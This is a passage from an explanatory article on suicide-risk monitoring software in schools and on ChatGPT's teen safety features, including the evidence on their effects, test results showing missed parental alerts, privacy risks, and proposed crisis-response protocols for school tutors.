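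Storing what students write also risks exposing it. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for records, it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, because Gaggle's links to its screenshots did not require a password. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender.

### Do the alerts prevent suicide?

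Neosho's record is the most striking evidence in favour of monitoring. The district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon, a rival to Gaggle, and then had none for four years. If the earlier average was typical, four years without a suicide would happen by chance only about three times in 10,000. But a district is most likely to buy such software after unusually bad years. Neosho had also been teaching students coping skills and where to find help, and Clements does not give the software full credit.

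The companies' own figures are harder to assess. GoGuardian says that counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates, but those counties may differ in other ways, such as having more counsellors. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticises this figure because Gaggle designed the measure itself.

In 2023, RAND, a non-profit research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of benefits or harms from the software. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that RAND's interviews did find cases in which the software had helped. In an essay for Time, RAND researchers point out that nobody has documented how many at-risk students the software misses, or whether flagged students get care. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* (2025) also concludes that there is too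 little data to know how well the software identifies students at risk.

Suicides are so rare that this gap is partly unavoidable. Suppose five in every 100,000 students die by suicide each year, and monitoring prevents a fifth of those deaths. A trial would need to follow about 7 million students in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could more easily measure whether flagged students get care sooner, and how many students treated for self-harm the software had failed to flag.

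Even an accurate alert achieves little if nobody can act on it. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor. Given the state of the evidence, a district with too few counsellors might reasonably spend the money on another one instead.

### What ChatGPT does when a teenager is in danger

Students who avoid the school laptop may turn to a chatbot on their phone. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says that when the software detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text and phone notification, unless they have opted out. If no parent responds, the case can go to the police or emergency services, according to The Decoder, a technology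 news site.

In January 2026, OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and when they are active, so it could apply its protections to children who had not given their real age. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which added alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT for Teens* that it limits what it shares with parents. Its rules for users under 18 forbid the model to claim feelings for them or encourage emotional dependence.

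Researchers at Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of its teen mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the teen mode an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The chatbot refused sexual role-play and encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But Fowler, a member of the same team, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that when clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was needed, the chatbot named a hotline in 23% of replies, down from 33% before the launch. It also referred teenagers to a specific health professional less often (58%, down from 68%).

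The parental alerts often failed to arrive. Testers posing as teenagers got none on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after an hour of talking about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. Fowler reports four alerts in the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) counts two, perhaps for part of the testing. Comparing alerts with prompts exaggerates the problem, since a conversation contains many prompts and may need only one alert.

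OpenAI disputed the findings and has said that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, though Fowler says the failures continued well after that. The testers were not real teenagers in crisis, so the results cannot measure how often OpenAI misses one. But if the institute is right that alerts depend on an account's history, a teenager who reveals a plan for the first time gets less protection than one who has sounded unhappy for weeks.

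Age prediction also failed. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, hinting that they were children and eventually saying they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in adult mode. A school tutor should not have this problem, because the school knows how old its students are.

### A stated intention and an inferred mood

A tutor that responds when a student says she wants to die does not need to track her mood. The two tasks differ in several ways:

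| | The student tells the tutor she wants to die | Software infers that she is depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Her own words, which a counsellor can read | A pattern in her writing or clicks over time |
| How to check | Ask whether the tutor understood her correctly | Ask about a feeling she has not mentioned |
| Cost of a false alarm | An awkward conversation, or a police visit if the school handles it badly | The same, and possibly a lasting record of her moods |
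| Cost of a miss | Possibly her life | Sometimes her life, if she never says anything |
| Who should know | A named counsellor, and others if she is in danger | Nobody by default |

Explicit words can still mislead, as the Tennessee and Arizona cases show. But unlike a deleted joke, a statement made to a tutor is addressed to something that can ask the student what she meant.

Mood tracking also produces more false alarms because it keeps checking students. Suppose software scores every student's mood once a day and has a 1% chance each day of wrongly flagging a student who is fine. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging her at least once over 180 school days is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 84%. In practice the errors would probably cluster around certain students, so the software would wrongly flag fewer students but flag some of them repeatedly.

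Some schools can already buy such tracking. O'Daffer and colleagues found that four of the 14 companies offered individual "wellness" or "risk" scores. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* (Adrian, Coifman and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier dashboard for high schools that graphed each student's estimated suicide risk and sentiment from social media posts. Staff can also use ordinary alerts in a similar way. In New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 students, free monitoring software has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, and staff give priority to students who trigger them often.

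The best objection to relying on explicit statements is that the students in most danger may say nothing. Clements valued the software for catching students who hid their distress well. But the alert that changed her mind came from an explicit search for a lethal dose, not an estimate of mood, so it is weak evidence for mood tracking.

### What a tutor needs before it can respond

Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for schools, has a protocol for responding to explicit statements. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport et al., 2025) reports that software screens everything students type for signs of suicide, violence or abuse. If it finds any, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If she says yes, it asks what is happening and how serious it is, directs her to a hotline such as 988, the US crisis line, and helps her make a safety plan,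 while school staff get an email and a text message. If she says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. This review catches students who deny the danger, though a day could be too long to wait.

The study does not show how well this protocol works. Distress fell slightly after one month among the 43 students who completed both surveys, but it had not fallen significantly after three months. There was no control group. The researchers measured general distress, not whether the chatbot recognised a crisis or whether staff responded in time.

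A developer should therefore test a protocol on realistic messages, including slang, jokes, poems and essays about suicide, and count both missed crises and false alarms. The developer should repeat the tests after updates, which can make responses worse, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT's hotline referrals.

The alert also needs to reach someone who is on duty and knows what to do. A school that has no such person at night should say so, and the tutor should direct students to a crisis line instead of implying that someone at school will read their messages. Alerts should normally go to a counsellor, and to the police only when a student is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them in time. Parents usually need to know, but an automatic message to them could endanger a student who is afraid of someone at home.

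Students need to know the limits of confidentiality before they start typing. The Alongside app tells them that chats are confidential unless they reveal a risk of harm, abuse or harassment. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that schools also explain what they track, who can see it and how they will use and store it.

None of this requires a history of the student's moods. The tutor can respond to the current conversation, and the school can record the alert and the staff's response separately from her academic file. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (2026), a guide for research ethics boards, suggests similar limits for a hypothetical model that predicts suicide risk. Only counsellors would use the model's output, which would stay out of official student records and could not lead to discipline.

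A school can survey all its students to find those who would otherwise say nothing. Keith Herman and colleagues at the University of Missouri developed a system that combines a student survey with a way to connect students to support. Some students will lie, and the school still needs enough staff to help those who tell the truth. But students can decide what to reveal, and a counsellor can start from the answers they chose to give.
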